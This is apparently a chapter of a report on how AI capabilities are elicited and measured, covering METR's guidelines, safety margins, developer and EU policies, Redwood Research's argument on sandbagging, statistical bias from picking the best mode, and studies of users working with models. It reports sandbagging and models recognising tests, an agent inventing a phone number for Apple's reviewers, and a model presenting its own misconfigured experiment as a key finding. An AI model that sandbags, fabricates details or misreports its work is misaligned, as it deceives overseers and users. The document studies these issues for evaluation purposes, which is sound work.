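Then they run the test set. They can still correct spurious failures, but not real ones, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching it and continuing from that point, or counting the run as a success. These options can give different scores. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 test tasks, and 12 of its failures are refusals or crashes. The score is 52% if the evaluators count all 12 as successes, but 45% if they rerun those tasks and the model completes 5. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the method can overestimate a model if evaluators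 wrongly treat some failures as spurious.

The guidelines also list warning signs. Poor results on easy tasks suggest a problem with the elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators tuned the mode too closely to the development tasks. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the software sometimes crashes. If the total falls after evaluators exclude or redo some runs, METR treats that as evidence that someone is gaming the test.

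The last step is to add a safety margin. If ê is the best mode the evaluators found, Δ is the margin and τ is the score at which a model counts as dangerous, the model passes only if

S(m, ê) + Δ < τ.

The margin has to cover the remaining elicitation gap and any improvements people may make before the next test. In a companion protocol, METR (2024) describes a score that makes such a margin easy to interpret. It groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes. The protocol adds up the model's success rates across the levels to get a total L, and converts it into a task length in hours:

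H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the first five levels and on none above them. These rates sum to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Adding a margin of one level for expected improvement would raise the horizon to 6.8 hours, and a margin of two levels would raise it to 27 hours. If the danger threshold were 8 hours, the model would pass with the smaller margin and fail with the larger one, so the decision depends on how much improvement the evaluators expect.

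Developers also have to allow for chance. A developer may want to be 95% confident that a model is below the threshold, but find that the confidence interval around its score includes the threshold. Under METR's rule, the developer then either reruns all the tasks until the whole interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or treats the model as above it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer to show that the model is safe.

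METR designed the protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. When it published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation with them, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The only limit it suggested is also out of date. In 2024, METR thought a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, but the leading models now have horizons well above one hour.

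### What developers and the European Union require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version in force since 8 July 2026) lists capabilities that call for stronger protection, including the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For models with this capability, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Testing in a weak mode can't support that argument, because someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model and run it in any scaffold.

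Yet the policy's main sections don't prescribe an elicitation procedure, so readers have to judge the elicitation from each report Anthropic publishes. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evidence every three to six months. It says it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In some cases outside reviewers must examine the report, and Anthropic wants them to know how evaluations can mislead.

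Anthropic's own record shows why this is worth checking. In October 2024, the company admitted in its public log of changes to the policy that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late to improve the elicitation, and it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

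Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Better elicitation doesn't solve this problem, because there is less room for a safety margin as models get closer to a threshold.

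The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers companies whose general-purpose AI models pose systemic risk. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects it to be used. Examples include fine-tuning the model and changing its compute allowance, scaffold, tools and prompts.

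Evaluators need to be only as good as the likely attackers, not as good as anyone could ever be, which makes the task more manageable. But people may disagree about who those attackers are, and a test based on what a lone amateur could do may greatly understate what a state laboratory could do.

The Future of Life Institute compares what eight developers report about their elicitation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found that Anthropic had varied the token limits in cybersecurity tests and allowed five attempts in some tests related to weapons. These details help a regulator see how much effort the developer put into elicitation, but the regulator still has to decide whether it was enough.

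### From a test score to a limit on risk

An evaluator who finds a low score in the strongest mode available still has to explain why the model won't do more harm than the score suggests. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, breaks this reasoning into steps. The developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) a model puts into a company's code each month. The developer then builds test tasks that resemble the real ones, elicits the model's best performance on them, and uses the results to estimate an upper limit on the harm.

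Redwood distinguishes two kinds of elicitation, which use similar techniques for different purposes. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold around it. A team of testers plays the part of the attackers. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the worst that the model itself might do in deployment, where real inputs could bring out behaviour that never appeared in the test. It uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the model as a stand-in for the real one.

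If the testers are at least as capable as the attackers, their results set an upper limit on what the attackers can do with the model. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to use the model. This argument fails when a developer publishes the weights, because no team can match all the researchers who will work on the model over the following years. Developers who keep the weights secure can repeat the test as methods improve and respond if the model becomes more dangerous.

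The argument about the model depends on more premises. A developer who relies on prompting starts with a helpful-only model, a version trained to carry out requests without refusing, and has to defend three claims:

- The developer has listed the ways the model might underperform. Redwood's list includes sandbagging, reluctance to do harm, and imitation of people on tasks where another approach would work better. The developer may have missed something.
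- Helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours. This is plausible for a habit that shows up in many tasks, such as refusing dangerous requests. It fails if the model underperforms only on a few important tasks that the training doesn't cover.
- Whatever remains is unlikely. A developer can point out that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it does worse on harder problems, as one would expect. None of this helps much with an ability whose normal level nobody knows, such as fooling a device that monitors the model's internal activity.

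If the developer can't show that sandbagging is unlikely, it can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. That argument has three premises of its own:

- If the model would sandbag on the test tasks, it also sandbags on the training tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and puts five in each set. If the task about colluding with other models lands in the test set, the model may sandbag on that task alone, and training would never correct it.
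- Training penalises underperformance. This fails if the people who grade the answers can't recognise better work, or if those who write the examples can't produce it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so an agent trained to copy people might do worse.
- The model stops underperforming when training penalises it. Developers may have too few examples for this, or the model may sandbag so rarely that the training signal hardly registers it. In reinforcement learning, a model could also avoid trying its best strategies, so the training never rewards them.

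Redwood thinks a few examples may often be enough to stop sandbagging, as they are for refusals, but calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Researchers can test these premises on models deliberately trained to hide an ability, although a model that learned to sandbag on its own might respond differently.

The claim that sandbagging is unlikely has probably weakened the most since Redwood wrote the essay, when it thought models were barely capable of the deceptive reasoning involved. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now tells evaluators to report when a model mentions that it may be in a test, and warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily sandbagging, but it has to recognise tests to sandbag only during them. By contrast, the argument about what people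 could get from a model doesn't depend on the model's intentions, and it is stronger as long as the developer controls the weights.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Trying many modes and reporting the highest score introduces a statistical error. Suppose an evaluator tries ten modes on 100 independent questions, and the model's true score is 50% in all of them. Each measured score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

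√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 50 + 1.54 × 5, or about 58%. There is a 25% chance that at least one mode scores 60% or more. An evaluator who reports the best result would credit the tuning with 8 points of improvement when no mode is better than any other.

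The error grows with the number of modes and shrinks with the number of questions. The table gives the expected best score when every mode has a true score of 50%.

| Modes tried | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

In practice the error is usually smaller, because the modes share the same questions. If the sample contains many easy questions, every mode scores higher, which doesn't affect which one comes first. When the modes' errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ten modes and 100 questions, it falls from 7.7 points to 5.4 when ρ is 0.5 and to 2.4 when ρ is 0.9. The gain is also smaller when one mode is clearly better than the rest, because that mode will score highest regardless of luck.

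In a safety evaluation, a score that is too high errs on the side of caution, but the size of the error depends on how many modes the evaluator tried. If two developers tested identical models, one in 100 modes and the other in two, the first developer's model would look more dangerous. A separate safety margin is a better way to be cautious, because the evaluator can decide how large to make it and state it openly.

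The usual remedy is to choose the mode using one set of questions and report its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends using two to five items to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% of the data to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. It also advises evaluators to record every setting they try and explain why they reject any.

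Holding back questions removes the upward error but increases the random error. With 100 questions, 25 of them for the final score, the standard deviation is 10 points, so a single result may well be further from the true score than the inflated 58%. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets matters more. An evaluator with 2,000 questions could tune on 500 and report on 1,500, which would reduce the standard deviation to 1.3 points. Even then, the reported score is for the mode that scored highest on the tuning questions, and it underestimates the maximum if another mode was better.

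Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tried two ways of correcting a similar error without setting questions aside. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks and estimated how well people could do by using the best model for each question. The error arises because picking the model with the highest average over its ten runs on a question favours models that got lucky.

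The first uses the fact that luck matters less as the number of runs, G, increases. They calculated the best score with different numbers of runs and fitted a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

best(G) = α + βG^(−λ),

where βG^(−λ) is the part due to luck. That part shrinks towards zero as G grows, so α is the estimate of the true best score. The simple curve only fits well from about 50 runs, so for their ten runs they used a more flexible version. The second correction is a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is, what topic it belongs to and how good each model is at that topic. It then picks the model with the highest estimated chance of success, which depends less on the luck of a few runs.

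The correction made little difference on most benchmarks. It lowered the estimated best score from 89.4% to 88.8% on average, but from 53.6% to 49.1% on BigCodeBench, a programming test. The average change was small partly because luck plays no part when a model always solves or always fails a question. Fowler and colleagues compared models and left prompts and settings for future work, but evaluators could apply the same correction to the modes of one model if they ran each mode several times. Ten runs leave some uncertainty about the correction, so held-out questions are safer when there are enough of them.

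### The maximum that nobody can observe

Even a perfect statistical correction covers only the modes that someone has tried, while the true maximum also includes untried prompts, scaffolds and budgets. Fowler and colleagues show how much the maximum can depend on which options are counted. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best single model solved 40.8% of the tasks. Choosing the best model for each task would raise this to 49.0%, and giving every model ten attempts at each task would raise it to 74.2%. The last figure assumes a perfect judge that costs nothing, so it may be unattainable in practice, but a better judge would bring results closer to it without any change to the models.

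METR accepts that evaluators can't rule out every improvement. If another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. METR asks evaluators to state only that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe their safety margin is large enough. To check these statements later, a second team can try to beat the test score, and evaluators can compare the model's later performance with their predictions. If the first team reported 45% with a margin of 10 points and the second reaches 65%, the margin was too small, and evaluators should use a larger one next time.

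Redwood Research limits the claim to the period until the next test. A developer tests the model under current conditions and tests it again as scaffolds and training methods improve. This works for a model on the developer's own servers, where a bad result can lead the developer to add safeguards or withdraw access. Once the weights are public, the developer can repeat the test but can't take the model back, so the first safety margin has to cover every later improvement in scaffolds and training methods.

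## The case for testing in the mode people actually use

Some people argue that evaluators should test a model with the tasks, tools and users it will have in practice. A standard test leaves these out, and a best-effort test replaces them with better ones. Experts may spend a month getting the best out of a model, but most users won't. A health service deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot needs to know how patients will do with it, and a firm needs to know whether its staff will get more done with a model. Much of the harm from AI also comes from ordinary use, for example when someone acts on a wrong answer.

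A user may leave out a crucial symptom, ask a vague question or ignore a correct answer. The released product may also refuse the question or pass it to a different model. A test that sends a well-written question straight to the model misses all of this, and good elicitation deliberately removes it. In the notation used earlier, the score to report under this view is Σ p(e) S(m, e), where the mode e includes the user.

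Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks that try to imitate paid work: the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that a model could do a whole job. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), polling shows that people who use AI for work mostly use it for only part of a task. A benchmark can therefore set realistic tasks without testing models the way most people use them at work.

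### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, propose giving an agent one long, messy task in the real world and studying closely what it does. They list five loose criteria, none of which settles the matter alone:

- The agent works in a real setting, such as the open internet, and not in a closed test environment.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
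- There is one task or a handful, not hundreds.
- People can step in when the agent hits an obstacle.
- The evaluators mainly read the record of the agent's work and don't rely on an average score.

They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. To grade a task automatically, someone has to specify it precisely, and developers can then train models on tasks just like it, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. Software maintainers would still reject many of the solutions that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a set of software bugs. On the other hand, an agent can fail a web task because it met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, even though it could have done everything else.

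Cost also limits what a benchmark can contain. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. A benchmark of 300 such tasks would cost about $6 million per model.

Allowing human help makes it harder to say what the agent achieved. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed alone, producing solutions that only appeared to meet the goal. One of them, Claude Code, succeeded when a person guided it. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to record when, why and how people intervene, so that readers can judge how much of the work the agent did itself.

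Open-world evaluations only partly fit the case for testing real use. The tasks are real, but Kapoor and colleagues want to find the upper limit of what agents can do with enough resources and some help getting past trivial obstacles. They see this as an early warning of abilities that may soon be widespread. This is close to the reasoning for testing in the strongest mode, and a typical user might get much less out of the same agent.

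### An agent that published an iPhone app

For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the steps around it, such as signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had a virtual Mac, an email account, a GitHub account and an Apple developer account.

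Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 of computing. The team also ran two rehearsals without contacting Apple and used them to fix bugs in the scaffold. In the real run, the agent wrote an app for breathing exercises and submitted it in 45 minutes. Apple approved it 10 days later.

The run cost about $1,000, but only about $25 of that went to building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went to checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Without being asked, the agent found a cheaper way to check partway through the run, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

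The team intervened five times. Four interventions resulted from Apple's rules or from flaws in the setup. For example, Apple deliberately stops software from approving certain security prompts, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. The fifth was avoidable, since the agent already had the login details it couldn't find. Its other error was inventing a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. The review went through anyway, and the team noticed the fake number only later, when reading the logs. The finished app works, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

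A pass mark would have left out most of this, including that the agent made up a phone number and that a spammer could submit more apps for about $25 each once the setup was done. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published.

Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial didn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection. The team suspects that the agent may have used a fictional number because they had told it this was a test. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, since at the usual 95% confidence level it rules out only success rates below 5%. It does show that the task is possible, which was the purpose of the trial, but a firm that wanted to publish apps this way would need many more runs.

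### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried something similar with its own staff's jobs. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* (February 2026) proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly and repeatedly checking how well AI does them. In the first attempt, the agents failed all the tasks researcher Anson Ho gave them.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger round that followed in October, in which six models received 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch graded the work by the criteria it would apply to an employee's, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

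Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that these scores don't mean the models are two thirds of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token budgets so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An evaluator would make the same error by treating the results of Verma's 8-token cap as a measure of ability.

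Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on Epoch's work. None of these newer models met the employee standard either, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, but the two tied on Epoch's tasks. The index may not measure something that matters in real jobs, but the evidence is weak. If Epoch's average gives its 11 tasks equal weight, a single task can move it by up to 9 points. Epoch also chose and graded the tasks itself, and another employer might value different things.

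These tests use real tasks but don't involve real users. An employee who noticed the tiny token budget could have corrected it in a minute, and the experiment might then have been useful. Epoch's score is therefore better evidence of how well AI can replace a worker than of how well it can help one, yet Epoch's polling suggests that most people use AI for help with part of a task.

The scores may also be hard to compare over time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score can stay flat while models take over more of the work.

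### Whether a model's score alone predicts results with users

The three views of testing differ most about users. Let A be the model's score on its own, P the score of people without the model, and J the score of people with it. A benchmark measures A, whether in a standard mode or the strongest one. Someone deciding whether to adopt the model wants to know how much it helps, which is J − P. If J closely followed A, evaluators could leave people out of their tests, which would be much cheaper.

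A randomised study led by the University of Oxford, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, is the clearest evidence that testing a language model on its own can't show how well people will do when they use it. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical situations, drawn from ten scenarios for which doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had a different chatbot released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

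| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| People without a model | no worse than with one | no worse than with one |

Models working alone scored at least 60 points higher at naming conditions than people using the models. The models could produce the right answers, but people who used them did no better than people who didn't.

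The transcripts show how this happened. When the researchers tested a model alone, they gave it the full description, whereas people wrote their own and often left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, usually among other suggestions, but many users didn't include it in their final answer. Bean and colleagues also tried having a second model play the patient, which would be a cheap substitute for a trial. The simulated patients did better than the people, and their results were poor predictors of the failures.

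These results don't show that chatbots are useless for medical advice. The models are two years old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out symptoms from a description, not experiencing them. But a higher A alone wouldn't fix the problem, because A was already close to 95%, so the improvement would have to come from the conversation.

Medical training doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each worked through 16 questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with a model. The invitations didn't mention that the model's answer or its sources would be wrong on some questions. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have, sometimes accepting incorrect answers. A benchmark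 score can't show how often people will do this, or how often they will fail to use correct answers, as the public often did in the Oxford study.

### Two trials in biology

Two studies of novices with mid-2025 models had quite different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked people with little biology experience to answer questions and complete computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet.

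After adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a large gain of about 3.4 times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, where odds are p / (1 − p). On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

Yet the models often did better alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent on four of the tests.

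| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench (biology research) | 42.2 | 60.5 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 27.8 | 10.7 on average, 21.1 for the best |

On the first two tests, a novice would have scored higher by copying a good model's answer. But about 83% of participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Although checking is usually a good habit, those who checked often had less knowledge of the subject than the model.

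Humanity's Last Exam is the exception, and Zhang and colleagues think that working back and forth with a model may help most on open-ended questions. A more mundane possible explanation is that a few participants found questions from this test posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early. The other comparisons also have a weakness, because different groups did different tests. Ten people did the multiple-choice and written tests, alternating between having models and not having them, while 47 others did the programming tasks, each randomly assigned to one condition.

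The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory with or without language models over eight weeks between June and August 2025. All participants had internet access and four hours of training in using language models. The models had no safety classifiers, so blocked answers can't explain the result.

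Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without. The ratio of the two rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out either a large benefit or a large disadvantage. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. They ran this analysis after seeing the data, and its range of 0.74 to 2.62 also includes no effect.

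This study had no group of models working alone, because a language model can't physically do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues could therefore compare their results only with benchmarks, on which the leading models already beat experts. They suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also involves skills that are hard to put into words, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

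Together, the two studies suggest that testing with users covers more than one mode. Similar people using models of the same generation gained a lot on computer tasks and little, if anything, in the laboratory. An evaluator studying real use therefore has to choose the task as carefully as they choose the users.

### Small samples and changing users

User studies cost much more than adding a thousand questions to a benchmark, and a study with too few participants may reveal very little. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while experts and forecasters predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. The real rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For an 80% chance, it would have needed a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as it had, each spending eight weeks in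 the laboratory.

Open-world evaluations are even harder to repeat. Websites change, companies update their rules, and an agent may find a description of an earlier agent's solution online. Kapoor and colleagues accept that one or two runs aren't enough to rank agents, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than they differ from another agent's. They propose publishing the logs so that others can check the account of what happened. This helps with errors of interpretation, but nobody can repeat the run under the same conditions. They therefore want to use open-world evaluations alongside benchmarks, which are better for comparing models.

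The results also go out of date quickly. People learn how to use a new tool, and developers redesign it around their mistakes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues expect novices to get better at using models for help, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In their trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one. Anyone who treats the low completion rate as a limit on what models can do for novices is assuming that such habits will last, but they might change within a year.

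It is less clear how fast those habits will change. In the same trial, after everyone had received four hours of training, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But the researchers didn't assign how much each person used the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit. A better test would be to give one randomly chosen group much more training and see whether J rises towards A.

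Averages are especially misleading about rare but serious harm. If 1% of users succeed at something dangerous, the average looks reassuring, but 1% of 100,000 users is 1,000 successes. Those who succeed probably also have the most skill, money and patience. The strongest mode is therefore a better guide to this risk, and a study of typical users can at most show how many people get close to it. The average is much more relevant to a hospital or an employer.

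Evaluators can reduce the delay by running smaller studies more often and comparing models directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants randomly received either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of their own working time to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task, but it measures how much time a newer model saves the person using it. Separate benchmark scores might have ranked the two models in the same order, but they wouldn't have measured the time saved. METR has also tested models in commercial coding tools, which are closer to everyday use than a research scaffold.

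## The case that capability exists only relative to a mode

A leaderboard, a safety team and a hospital could each test the same model properly, using different modes, and reach different conclusions about what it can do. Each of the three views so far favors the mode that suits its purpose. A fourth view is that there is no fact about what the model can do beyond how it performs in each mode. Whether this view is right depends on what it means to say that a model can do something.

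### What it means for a model to try

On a simple definition, a model can add if it reliably gives the right sums under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that most machine learning researchers use this definition. They object that a model can give the right sum without adding. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model has only repeated a number. Similarly, GPT-4 had largely memorised a published set of cause-and-effect pairs, so its correct answers on them were poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

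Harding and Sharadin, who are philosophers, propose a conditional analysis instead. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They don't mean that the model has intentions. An output counts as an attempt at addition if addition explains it better than anything else the model might be doing, and an evaluator can check this by changing the input:

- A change that matters to the task should change the output. If 23 becomes 24, the model should stop answering 57.
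- A change that doesn't matter should leave the output alone. "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should still produce 57.

The model told to output 57 fails the first check. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 might say 57, but it would probably fail the second check, because its answer would change when the user rephrased the question. A model that answers 56 to 23 + 34 however the user phrases it, and 57 to 24 + 34, passes both checks, so it is trying to add even though it gets the sums wrong.

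The first check would also expose the flaw behind Phi-4-Reasoning's near-perfect score on Manik and Wang's copy of TruthfulQA, in which the correct answer was always option A.

To evaluate a model this way, Harding and Sharadin would ask it many questions under several sets of conditions and discard every output that isn't an attempt to answer. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions. Suppose a model answers 57 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 3 wrong and refuses 40. Its score is 57%, but it succeeded in 95% of its attempts. Only the three wrong answers count against its ability, although the refusals still matter to anyone who wants to use it. If it had attempted only three questions, getting all three right would be little evidence of the capability.

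If we count only successes that come from attempts, the score splits into two factors:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

A model's score depends on how often it attempts the task and how often its attempts succeed, and different elicitation methods affect different factors. Harding and Sharadin think that worked examples in a prompt make the model more likely to attempt the intended task, while chain-of-thought prompting makes its attempts more likely to succeed. Refusal training mostly lowers the attempt rate. If it cut that rate from 95% to 5% and 80% of attempts still succeeded, the score would fall from 76% to 4% with no loss of ability.

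The hardest case for this account is refusal training that works perfectly. If no prompt could make the model attempt to write hate speech, most people would say that it had lost the ability. The conditional analysis seems to imply that the model still has the ability, because it might well succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin can avoid this by also requiring that the attempt be practically available to the model, which depends on how likely the model is to make it. But that likelihood depends on the prompt and the other conditions, so this solution makes ability depend more heavily on the mode.

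### Where the model ends and the test begins

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the temperature, the content filters and even the tokenizer. An evaluator can vary all of these when testing whether the model has a general ability, but when testing what a released product can do, the evaluator holds fixed whatever its users can't change. In a web application, the evaluator may be able to vary only the prompt. A product with a perfect filter against malware would therefore be unable to write malware, even though the model inside it could.

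They accept that this boundary is largely a convention, and suggest as a rule of thumb that anything fixed across all evaluations can count as part of the model. This has an odd consequence for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2. Outside testers can't turn off its thinking, so for them thinking would be part of the model. If Anthropic's staff can turn it off, then for them it is a background condition, and the two groups mean different things by "Claude Fable 5.2".

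Agents raise the same problem on a larger scale. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may have an ability with a scaffold that it lacks without one. Their example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. With these steps, the model could play reasonably well. Whether the model itself could play Hanabi depends on whether we count the steps as outside help or as part of the player.

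### Competence and performance

Linguists have long distinguished what people know about their language from how they use it on a particular occasion. In 1965, Noam Chomsky called the knowledge competence and its use performance. A tired speaker who makes a grammatical slip still knows the grammar. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies the distinction to AI, using competence for having a capability and performance for successfully showing it. If this is right, changing the mode changes a model's performance but not its competence.

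Harding and Sharadin reject HELM's practice of giving every model the same prompt, because a shared prompt compares the models' performance and not necessarily their competence. They would instead look for the conditions in which each model does best. An evaluator still couldn't put the answer in the prompt, because repeating it wouldn't count as an attempt at the task.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) is an early study of this distinction, now mainly of historical interest because its models are long out of date. It compared two ways of testing a model's knowledge of English. One is to read the probabilities that the model gives to words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The other is to quote the phrase and ask the model which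 word is most likely to come next. A correct answer requires both knowledge of the grammar and the ability to report it.

Hu and Levy tested three small Flan-T5 models from Google and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence, using 384 simple statements and 222 items from news articles that were too recent for the training data
- choosing the more plausible of two endings, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview"
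- judging one sentence at a time, such as "Every child have studied"
- choosing the better of two sentences that differ only in a detail, such as "has" or "have".

Hu and Levy tried three prompts for each task. The word probabilities generally gave results at least as good as the prompted answers. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They suggested that the probabilities might represent a model's competence and the prompted answers its performance.

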